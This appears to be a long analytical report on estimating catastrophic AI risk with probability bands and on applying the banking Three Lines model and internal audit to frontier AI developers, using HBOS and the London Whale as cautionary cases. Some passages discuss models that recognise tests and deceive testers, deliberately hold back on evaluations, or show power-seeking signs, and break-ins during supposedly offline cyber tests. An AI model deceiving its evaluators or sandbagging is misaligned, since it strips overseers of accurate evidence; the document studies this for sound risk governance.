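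Near misses are better evidence that a particular safeguard is weak than of how likely a catastrophe is. A developer that finds four break-ins through the same misconfiguration has found a definite weakness in its test environments. Once it fixes the fault, the number of past break-ins is a poor guide to how many will happen the following year.

### Measuring something that stands for the risk

Campos and colleagues propose that a developer first set a risk tolerance and then translate it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator shows how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold, or development stops.

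Suppose, again with invented figures, that a board will accept a 0.1% yearly chance that criminals use its model to disable a power grid. Its analysts think that a model with a certain hacking score would raise that chance to 2% without safeguards. The safeguards must therefore prevent 95% of the risk. If a stronger model would raise the chance to 10%, they must prevent 99%. Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the risk without safeguards and the required protection) determine the third. If a developer sets a capability threshold without stating a tolerance, nobody can tell whether safeguards that prevent 95% of the risk are enough.

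The weak point in such an estimate is the step from a test score to a probability of disaster, such as 2%. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a given amount, such as ten percentage points, and building the test from those tasks. They also want testers to look for dangers that the original analysis missed. They give the example of a model that can read very long documents, which might learn dangerous material from what a user supplies even if its training left that material out.

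Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried a full calculation for nine kinds of cyberattack. One of them concerns gangs of about ten people who exploit a weakness in a small company's public website, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. These are some of the inputs for a world in which the attackers get no real help from AI:

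| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of reaching other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
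| Chance that the victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Five more steps, including stealing the data and encrypting the files, each have a most likely probability of success of 80–90%. Multiplying the most likely values for all the technical steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attack works. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would then succeed about 130 times and collect about 38 ransoms.

These inputs are estimates built on other estimates. To get ten gangs, the modellers started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware suppliers and assumed that 200 of them were groups of the right size. They kept 40% of those to account for the size of company attacked, 40% of the remainder to account for the combination of theft and encryption, and 29% of what was left to account for the method of entry. They chose 200 attempts after three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. To get 350, they assumed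 that one attack in ten succeeds. If the rate is 6.4%, the same calculation gives about 550, so an error in one input carries over into another.

The low and high values imply anything from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. Murray and colleagues combined thousands of random draws from the ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Multiplying all the low values together and all the high ones would make the 90% range too wide, because independent errors rarely all point the same way. When adding the effect of AI, the team took all the values in each draw from a single expert, so that someone who was optimistic about one step could be optimistic about the others too.

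The researchers found that AI as capable as the best models in late 2025 raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But human experts estimated AI's effect only for the attack on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five kinds of security specialist. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

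In two scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that AI made attacks less harmful, partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's. The narrower ranges excluded rare, very costly outcomes, which lowered the average. Catastrophe estimates are especially sensitive to this kind of omission. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

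A newer risk model, from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), replaces multiple benchmarks with one demanding test, a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. No AI model released before 2026 completed it. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. With so few attempts, a result of two in ten is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 3% to 56%. Results also improve when testers let a model work for longer, so a score means little unless they report how long they allowed.

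The researchers start from about $500bn of cybercrime damage a year worldwide. Their figures imply that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add roughly $67bn a year. The starting figure has a 90% range of $100bn to $1 trillion, which alone would give a range of about $13bn to $135bn for the added damage. The true uncertainty is larger because the other inputs, including the number of extra attacks and the effect of restricting access, are illustrative values that the researchers chose themselves.

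Even the low end of the range is well above $1bn, the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under two American state laws. The comparison is only rough, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, because the laws refer to a single incident and the model adds up a year of attacks. An extra $67bn spread over a million frauds would not meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

When the cyber model's structure was applied to biological weapons, the evidence was judged too thin to support a number. This finding matters more than the precision of the cyber model. Cybercrime happens every day, so a model of it can start from data on attempts, successes and losses. In a model of a biological attack that kills millions, almost every input would be somebody's opinion.

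### Opponents who adapt and models that suspect a test

Attackers look for the weakest part of a system, so misuse can't be modelled as random failure in the way that a generator breakdown at a power station can. Suppose there are three ways to misuse a model, with success rates of 1%, 1% and 5%. An analyst who assumes that attackers choose at random will expect 2.3% of attempts to succeed. Attackers who know which route works best will use the third and succeed 5% of the time. If the developer closes that route, they will move to one of the others, and the success rate will fall to 1% rather than zero.

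The number of attackers also changes, rising when an attack becomes easier and falling when it stops being profitable. Attackers' methods change as well. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for both stealing and encrypting data, increasingly only steals it. A model that required both steps would now miss many of the group's attacks. Defenders adapt too, but Murray and colleagues left new defences out of the first version of their models and assumed that attackers could get around a developer's safeguards. An estimate for a real release would have to include both new defences and the effect of those safeguards.

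Tests are less informative if the model can recognise them. Wisakanto and colleagues list deliberate deception among the hazards an assessor should consider. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a model with this tendency shows it in every test unless it recognises the test, in which case it passes. If such a model recognises the test 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the tendency exists from 10% to about 1.1%. If it recognises the test 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.1%. A hundred more tests will not help much if the same clue gives them all away. This is another common-cause failure, in which the tests are the safeguards that fail together.

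Success on a test proves that a model can do something, but failure may mean only that the testers prompted the model badly or stopped too soon, or that the model held back. A test score used as a risk indicator is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the model's ability, and the upper end of the probability range should allow for abilities that the tests did not reveal.

### Asking experts

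When nothing else is available, an assessor can ask people who know the subject for their estimates. The largest exercise of this kind on human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and read one another's arguments. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

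The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. If either group is right, the other is wrong by a factor of about six to eight, even though both had read much the same arguments.

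The institute later checked the questions that had resolved by 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. But people who did well on the short-term questions gave about the same estimates of long-term risk as people who did badly. These results therefore give no reason to prefer one group's forecast of extinction, and could hardly do so this early, because the forecasts run to 2100.

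A company cannot simply copy these numbers into its risk matrix. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 12% chance of catastrophe is about 0.16% a year and a 2.1% chance is about 0.03%. A board with a limit of 0.1% a year would find the risk too high according to the experts and acceptable according to the superforecasters. But hardly anyone thinks the risk is the same every year. The forecasts also cover every AI system in the world, while the board is deciding about one. And a disaster that killed ten million people would fall far below the tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

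How an organiser combines experts' estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. If five people give 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 2.2%. The average depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, whereas the median would be the same if that estimate were 1% instead of 10%. Neither method is correct in general, so a company should publish the individual estimates and say how it combined them.

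Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to take part in their Delphi study, and nine agreed. For each question, each specialist gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They met to discuss their reasons, then answered again in private. Each specialist had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other scenarios.

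Averaging the specialists' answers can hide mistakes and large disagreements. One specialist, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the one supplied for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some specialists whose best guesses were far from the group's gave suitably wide ranges, but others were as confident as anyone. The specialists agreed much more on the chance that a step would succeed than on the number of attackers or the damage, which have no upper limit and largely determine whether an event is a catastrophe.

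### Allowing for a flawed argument

All these methods rest on an argument that could itself be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) proposed a correction in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper prompted by claims that a particle accelerator could not possibly destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

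Suppose an argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is right adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

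Even careful experts sometimes leave important physics out of their calculations. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed this mistake.

In practice, the correction limits how low a risk a developer can claim. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its safety argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe if it does, it cannot honestly report a risk below 0.01% a year, however strong the rest of the argument is. To report a lower risk, it needs a second argument that would still hold if the first failed, which rules out two arguments that both rely on the model being unable to deceive its testers.

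The difficult term is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. In that case, the assessor has to fall back on the estimate they would have made without the argument, which may still be low. People will disagree about that estimate, and a company could choose one so small that the correction becomes negligible. But it would have to publish the figure, and readers could then ask why a model whose main safety argument had failed would still be so safe.

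### What a defensible band looks like

Suppose a developer wants to state the chance that criminals using its new model will stop card payments across a country for a day within a year of release. Its assessors combine a fault tree, tests of the model and a survey of outside experts. They conclude that the chance is 0.05–1% if nobody steals the model and 2–10% if somebody does, and they put the chance of theft at 1–5%. The low end of the total is

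0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.07%

and the high end, by the same calculation, is about 1.5%. The band covers a factor of about 20 and crosses three of Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood levels. Putting it in one cell of a matrix would hide most of what the assessors know about their own uncertainty. They can draw it as a bar across several cells instead.

The statement should give the conditional figures as well as the total, so that the board can see what it can change. At the high end, theft accounts for a third of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that one danger may consist of several interacting scenarios, none of them dominant, so the assessors should also list the routes they considered and the ones they left out.

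Developers should record the source of each probability estimate, such as 300 attacks on the filter, the views of nine specialists, or one manager's guess. They should also date the estimate and list the events that would make it outdated, such as an upgrade to the model, a new way round the filter, or a rival's release of a similar model. An estimate may be useless a month later if testers have since given the model better tools.

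If the board's limit is 0.5% a year, it falls inside this band, so the assessors cannot tell the board that the risk is within tolerance. Quoting the middle of the band would not change that. The board can delay the release, commission evidence that might narrow the band, or strengthen the safeguards until the upper end falls below 0.5%. It can also accept more risk, but the minutes will then show that it raised the limit after seeing the estimate.

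## How the Three Lines model divides the work, and its record in banks

A probability band is useful to a board only if someone is willing to report when its upper end exceeds the limit. The Three Lines model has different people estimate the risk, challenge the estimate and check the work, because the people who build an AI model have the most to gain from its release. Banks have used the Three Lines model for about two decades, and some lost billions while using it.

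### The 2013 and 2020 versions

In the IIA's 2013 version, the first line is the staff who bring in revenue, as Arndorfer and Minto explain in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (2015). These employees handle every transaction, so they have the best chance of noticing an error early. The second line sets requirements for the first line's controls and monitors whether staff meet them. Internal auditors, the third line, cannot watch everything, so at least once a year they identify the units with the most residual risk and concentrate on those. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and can meet it without senior managers present. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines.

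The 2020 revision, the IIA's *Three Lines Model*, has three main actors: a governing body (usually the board), management and internal audit. The first and second lines both belong to management, and only internal audit is independent of it. The board delegates work and resources to managers, who report back to it, and oversees internal audit separately. The board remains ultimately accountable for how the organisation is run. The revision also puts more weight on cooperation. The Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020) attributes success to coordination and communication between the roles.

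Cooperating with the first line can make it harder for the second line to challenge it. Both lines are part of management, so the chief executive oversees both the people who propose a risk rating and those who dispute it. Schuett's plan for AI companies addresses this by having the chief risk officer also report to a risk committee of the board.

| Role | In a bank | In Schuett's AI company |
|---|---|---|
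| Governing body | Board | Board, with a risk committee and an audit committee |
| First line | Trading and lending desks | Research and product teams |
| Second line | Risk, compliance, finance and model validation | Risk team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance team |
| Third line | Internal audit | Internal audit, reporting to the audit committee |
| Outside the lines | External auditors and bank supervisors | External assurance providers |

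### Who would do what in an AI company

In Schuett's scheme, the research lead or product manager in charge of a particular model holds first-line responsibility at the lowest level, and one executive, such as the chief scientific officer, holds it at the highest. Splitting the executive's responsibility between two people can dilute it.

In the second line, the chief risk officer alone is accountable for the risk management process. A legal team belongs here if it only gives advice, but in the first line if it is responsible for making sure the company complies with the law. Most big technology companies already had risk departments when Schuett was writing in 2023, though these dealt mainly with threats to the business, such as lawsuits. Schuett would have them cover harm to society as well. A separate AI risk team could leave people unsure who was responsible for what.

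Schuett advises against using safety and ethics researchers as the second line, even though they know how models go wrong, because they rarely think of risk management as their job. Arguably a better reason is that safety researchers often build the safeguards. A team that trained a model to refuse dangerous requests would be judging its own work if it also had to challenge the estimate of how often the refusals fail.

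But a risk department without such people may not understand the tests well enough to question them. It could borrow safety researchers who did not work on the model, and have the chief risk officer, instead of their usual manager, assess their work for the department.

Internal audit's job includes checking whether the division of work between the other two lines makes sense. Microsoft and Alphabet had internal audit departments in 2023, but Schuett thought such departments often neglected the risks of AI to society. Medium-sized research labs usually had no internal audit and would have to give the job to at least one person. Outside directors need that person because they work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them.

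### One rating on its way to the board

Suppose a developer's board will accept at most a 0.5% chance that criminals using its new model stop a country's card payments for a day within a year of release. The research lead proposes a band of 0.07–0.4%. This assumes, again with invented figures, that the chance is 0.05–0.3% if nobody steals the model and 2–10% if somebody does, and that the chance of theft is 1%. The upper end is

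0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.4%

The risk team cannot repeat every test, so it focuses on the input that matters most, the chance of theft. In a recent security exercise, hired intruders reached the servers that hold the model. The risk team thinks a 5% chance of theft is more realistic, which raises the upper end of the estimate to about 0.8%. The rating is within the limit only if the chance of theft is below about 2%.

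Neither team persuades the other, so the chief risk officer sends the board's risk committee both bands, the reasons for each, and the 2% figure that the decision depends on. If the teams had privately settled on 2% instead, the upper end would have been 0.49%, and the committee would have seen a rating just inside the limit with no sign of the disagreement.

Internal auditors ask where the 1% came from, whether the risk team saw the full results of the security exercise, and whether the team's objection reached the committee unaltered. They do not add a third estimate of the risk of theft, because they would have to defend it the next time they audited the method. If they found that the 1% dated from before the company gave contractors access to the servers, they would report that the figure was out of date without saying what it should be.

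The board must now choose whether to refuse the release, delay it until the security team has evidence that the chance of theft is below 2%, or go ahead and accept a risk that may be as high as 0.8%. If it goes ahead, the directors cannot later claim that they were not informed of the risk.

### The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Existing bodies at frontier AI developers fit these roles only roughly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company and recommends safeguards for its most capable models. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The group does second-line work, the leadership decides on behalf of management, and the committee is part of the governing body.

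The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to take away the leadership's power to override the group. This would give the group's advice more force but also change its role. A body that can block a release shares responsibility for the releases it allows, so somebody else would have to question its judgement. A smaller change would be to let the leadership overrule the group only after the board committee had heard the group's objections.

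The group's membership matters as well as its power, because leaders who also run the teams that build the models or the safeguards would be judging their own work. Schuett named OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 as a rare example of a dedicated risk team at a research lab. OpenAI has since dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups, according to *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post based on Financial Times reporting. If the testers' managers are now responsible for getting models released, OpenAI has moved part of its second line into the first, even if the testers are just as good in their new groups.

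OpenAI's risk records have become more useful to an auditor. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this record. However, the published risk tiers still describe what a model can do and give no probabilities. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that leaders including the Head of Safety Systems and the general counsel can propose changes to the framework. Anyone who builds safeguards and also helps write the rules for judging them has duties in two of the three lines.

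At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approve the Risk Reports, normally before the board hears about them. But the officer also runs the process that produces the reports, and the chief executive leads the company that wants to sell the products being rated. Outsiders provide some of the missing independence. METR has reviewed parts of the reports, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic has committed to third-party audits.

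Published rules show who may overrule whom at these companies, but not how people use their powers. Only minutes or testimony could show how often OpenAI's leaders have rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or what Anthropic's directors asked when the misalignment rating went up. Schuett had similar trouble in 2023, finding no mention of the Three Lines model in the big technology companies' securities filings and other publications, and no public sign that the research labs used it.

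### What the surveys measured

Most large companies outside technology say they use the model. Schuett cites a 2015 survey by Huibers of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed it. That figure excludes people who had never heard of the model, so the share among all respondents would be lower. In a 2021 survey by Bantleon and others, 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said they had implemented the model, and the figure for financial institutions was 96%.

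The respondents in both surveys were auditors, whose own department is one of the three lines, and neither figure shows that the model reduced risk. In 2023, Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether it does and found none. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, Carcello and others found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The audits may have made the business safer, or they may only have reassured the managers. Andersen and others studied Denmark's 500 largest companies and linked first- and second-line practices to better financial results, but those results matter little to the public if the harm falls outside the company.

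Schuett suggests some reasons for the lack of evidence. Researchers can't easily assign companies at random to different structures, and companies apply the model in such different ways that they are hard to compare. Scholars also tend to study profits because that is what practitioners care about. Even good evidence from banks might not carry over to companies built around research, whose products can do many more kinds of harm. The model's effect probably depends mostly on how a company implements it, and the best available evidence about implementation comes from official inquiries into banks where it went wrong.

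### HBOS

HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, failed in 2008. According to the regulators' report on the failure, published by the Bank of England, the accountants PwC had endorsed the design of the bank's three lines in 2004, provided that the central risk department was rigorous and had "teeth".

The department could not veto any decision. The first Group Risk Director later described the role as having influence but no authority. Her background was in sales, and neither of her two successors had a background in risk. By the end of 2005, the bank's three most senior and best-qualified risk staff had left. Other risk staff worked inside the lending divisions as part of the first line, and their pay depended on how well those divisions performed.

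The most serious gap concerned corporate loans. In practice, the heads of the Corporate and International divisions approved large loans in each other's divisions. The central risk department later checked a sample to see whether staff had followed the approval process. Internal auditors did not judge the quality of the lending because they thought the risk department or the divisions had the necessary expertise. Each line therefore did some work, but nobody independent of the lenders routinely assessed whether the loans were good.

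The regulators concluded that HBOS was wrong to leave credit decisions out of internal audit's work. An AI developer could repeat this mistake if its auditors took "test the method, not the number" too literally. Auditors don't have to assess the probability themselves, but they need to make sure that somebody competent and independent has challenged it.

Disagreements also disappeared before they reached the outside directors. Angela Smith, a former head of financial and operational risk, told the investigators that the second line came under pressure to agree a position with the divisions in advance, like the private compromise on 2% in the payments example. The audit committee's papers were consistently upbeat. When internal audit rated a major project on capital rules "red" for eight months in a row, the minutes recorded no real criticism, and a reader had to go back through old minutes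 to notice the repeated red ratings. Only one of the six people who served on the committee in the years under review had operational banking experience.

No one added up the major risks across the bank either. A group-wide risk committee could have done so, but it met only once, in January 2005. A company makes the same kind of error when its assessors rate ten routes to a catastrophe separately without adding up the risks.

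People inside the bank noticed many of these problems. In 2006, an internal audit review reported overlapping work and confusion about who did what in the second and third lines. Another internal review in 2008 still called for clearer roles, and the regulators found little evidence that the bank had acted in between. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated that losses in three divisions would have made HBOS insolvent however well it had been funded (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”*, 2013).

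### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's staff disregarded many warnings in 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. In the first three months of the year, its traders tripled the portfolio's nominal size from $51bn to $157bn. The trades were so large that they disturbed world markets, and the press began to speculate about a "London Whale". The portfolio lost at least $6.2bn that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

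The London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, as Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports, and the bank responded by changing how it measured risk. In February, one of its risk gauges projected a possible loss of $6.3bn. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to a news summary, ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The gauge may have given false alarms at other times, so one accurate warning does not prove that it was well calibrated. But a second line that finds a warning implausible should work out what is wrong with it, and record the answer, before ignoring it.

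The traders also hid part of the loss. They had usually valued each contract near the middle of the range of market prices. As losses grew, they chose prices at the favourable end. This let them report a loss of $719m for the first quarter instead of about $1.2bn. The bank's controller reviewed the valuations in May and largely upheld them as consistent with industry practice. In July, after investigators listened to recorded calls in which staff disparaged their own figures, the bank added $660m to its first-quarter losses.

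The firms on the other side of the trades had objected much earlier. They discovered that JPMorgan's investment bank valued identical contracts differently than the Chief Investment Office did, and their collateral disputes with the Office reached $690m. They had money at stake and could compare the two valuations. Frontier AI developers have no trading partners who lose money when a catastrophe rating is too low. A developer's board therefore has to pay somebody to challenge low ratings, and protect that person when the challenge is unwelcome.

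### Four weaknesses and a fourth line

Arndorfer, of the Bank for International Settlements, and Minto, of Utrecht University, trace failures like these to four weaknesses. One is that the first line's bonuses depend on profits. At UBS, a Swiss bank that nearly collapsed in the financial crisis, top managers received general reports that understated the bank's exposure to American mortgages. Arndorfer and Minto suggest smaller bonuses, paid only to staff who also meet a target for controlling risk.

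Second-line departments often lack real independence. They formally report to the board but deal with senior managers every day, and over time they may come to see risks as the traders do. They can also lack expertise, because first-line jobs pay better. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Staff in the back office and risk departments questioned him repeatedly, but he gave them false answers and nobody pressed him hard enough.

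Internal auditors may still look in the wrong place or report too late. UBS's auditors examined the right trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but took months to finish their report. A similar delay could make an audit at an AI company useless. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic's models changed enough that the company needed a new set of ratings.

Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line of external auditors and bank supervisors. Both would stay outside the bank but have a defined role in its system of control and share information with internal audit. A supervisor could use an internal auditor's findings to decide what to inspect, and an external auditor could learn about the supervisor's concerns. They warn that poor information flows could create new problems, and that more disclosure is not always better. People may behave differently when they know a regulator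 will read what they write. The rules would therefore have to specify which information each party can see.

At both HBOS and JPMorgan, outsiders knew a good deal about the bank. KPMG attended HBOS's audit committee and thought its governance good, though it had concerns about the corporate division. Work to satisfy regulators may have distracted HBOS's risk department from challenging the bank's lending staff, according to the regulators' own report. According to Mother Jones, JPMorgan's supervisor received reports showing hundreds of limit breaches, but its officials told the Senate they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. Giving such outsiders a formal place in the model would not by itself have made them act, but it could help if they also had a duty to respond to certain warnings within a fixed time.

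### When everyone is responsible

Adding a line also strengthens an older objection, made by critics Schuett cites, that putting several people in charge leaves no one really in charge. A researcher may be less careful with an estimate because the risk team will check it, while the risk team may rely on internal audit, and the auditors may assume that the researcher knows best.

After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in many banks. The commission found that the system had blurred responsibilities, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line. In much of the system, people followed processes without using judgement. When senior bankers could not claim ignorance, they said that everyone had taken part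 in the decision. The commission called this "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the murder.

The commission's remedy was compatible with the three lines but assigned each important duty to a named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a committee. If the bank then broke the rules, that person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. In its *Response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the Bank of England backs the principle that responsibility "too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

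An AI developer could adopt this idea without waiting for a law. The board paper in the payments example could name the research lead who endorses the 1% estimate of theft, the risk officer who disputes it, and the executive who recommends release. But people who expect blame may push every estimate upwards or stop writing down their doubts. The company would therefore need to judge them on whether their reasoning was sound when they gave it, especially since the outcome would almost never show who was right about a rare catastrophe.

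Defenders of the model answer that its faults lie in how companies use it. Schuett takes the criticisms seriously but does not think they discredit the whole model, and notes that critics have also warned that extra lines add complexity. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, calls the model "a force for good" while listing disputed responsibilities and duplicated work among its problems. Banks have kept adjusting the model. According to the trade-press article *The three lines of defence*, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander are among those that have added intermediate lines or assigned staff by what they do instead of by department. Bankers quoted in the article also found it expensive to place risk controllers in the first line.

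This defence is partly fair, because a company that appoints unqualified risk directors would probably fail under any structure. But if almost every bank needs years of adjustment to make the model work, a frontier AI developer should not expect much protection from it in the first year.

### The case for using it in AI companies

Schuett nevertheless recommends the model, for three reasons that rest more on plausibility than on data. One is that it can reveal risks that nobody is managing. Two teams may each think the other is dealing with a danger, or the person in charge may lack the time or knowledge to deal with it. A sceptic could reply that such gaps are rare or involve only minor risks. Schuett points to "moderate" and "severe" cases in a public database of AI incidents, but concedes that nobody knows how many arose from gaps in responsibility.

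HBOS complicates this argument. It had all three lines, but a gap in the oversight of loan quality still opened, partly because internal audit believed that others had the expertise. The model did help people see the problem, since the bank's own auditors reported the confusion in 2006. Closing the gap also required making someone responsible for fixing it by a set date.

The second reason, which Schuett considers one of the best, is that internal auditors can find practices that look good on paper but don't work. Schuett argues that this applies even to companies that already test their most important models thoroughly, because careful tests can still miss human errors and deliberate attempts to get round a safeguard. Schuett adds that the people who now do such checks at AI companies usually have other main duties and are not independent of management.

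The break-ins during Anthropic's supposedly offline cybersecurity tests support this reply. An auditor who had asked for proof that the test environments were disconnected might have found the fault much sooner. Checking a method in this way requires no opinion about the probability of a catastrophe.

Finally, internal audit gives the board its own source of information. The directors can replace the chief executive or block a deal, but they need to know about problems to use these powers sensibly. External auditors could report some of these problems, but Schuett notes that outsiders may lack context, that companies may refuse to show them sensitive research, and that they usually examine the company at a single point in time. Critics in other industries complain that internal auditors step in too late or side with managers. Schuett thinks this depends on who the auditors are and how the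 company sets up their unit, so their reporting line and pay matter.

At HBOS, the head of internal audit had unrestricted access to the chair of the audit committee but formally reported to the finance director. PwC found 16 fewer staff in the audit unit than it would have expected, and 68% of the unit's staff held a relevant professional qualification, compared with more than 80% at leading firms. The directors who received the unit's reports were mostly not bankers, and a member of the audit team recalled that they asked questions but were easily placated. An AI developer that hires good auditors also needs directors who can tell when an answer about a model's safety is evasive.

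## What internal audit would check in a frontier developer

An internal auditor at a frontier AI developer would mainly check whether the company's tests, safeguards and risk ratings work as managers have told the board they do, and would spend little time estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Such checks might have caught this failure early.

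### Who counts as an internal auditor

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that these companies need a permanent unit that evaluates their risk management, is independent of senior managers, and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee. This is what "internal audit" means in corporate governance, though the term can also refer loosely to any audit that a company's own staff carry out.

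AI developers already do a lot of the first kind. Anthropic, for example, has set up a team to demonstrate how its methods for making models behave as intended could fail. Such a team may test a model harder than any auditor would. But unless it reports to the board, managers can decide what it examines and what the directors hear about its findings.

Anthropic also had a copy of its Mythos 5 model review the misalignment section of its August Risk Report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model's response described the section as largely faithful but included three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Auditors need that kind of access to internal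 records, but this reviewer was one of the models under assessment.

In Schuett's plan, the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are and what the company is doing about them. The head of internal audit separately tells the board how far it can trust that report.

### Schuett's case and its limits

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests of its models might mislead the board. The company may never have tested for some dangerous ability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who interpret the results may have built the model and want to release it. And a model may learn to deceive its testers.

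Auditors could compare the company's list of tests with other developers' lists, and check how well early results predict later ones. If they had the skills, they could run their own tests for deception. Schuett also suggests that auditors oversee the meetings where staff discuss results, and that they challenge biased interpretations. This is close to second-line work, so an auditor who helped to settle an interpretation should not audit it afterwards.

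Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but the same incentive applies to any rule that can delay a release.

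Third, internal audit could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking behaviour in a model, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead, without sensitive information leaving the company. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal audit.

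In a 2023 survey by Schuett and others, a large majority of the 51 experts who replied agreed that developers should have an internal audit unit. When they answered, no frontier developer was known to have tried this, so the survey doesn't measure how well it works.

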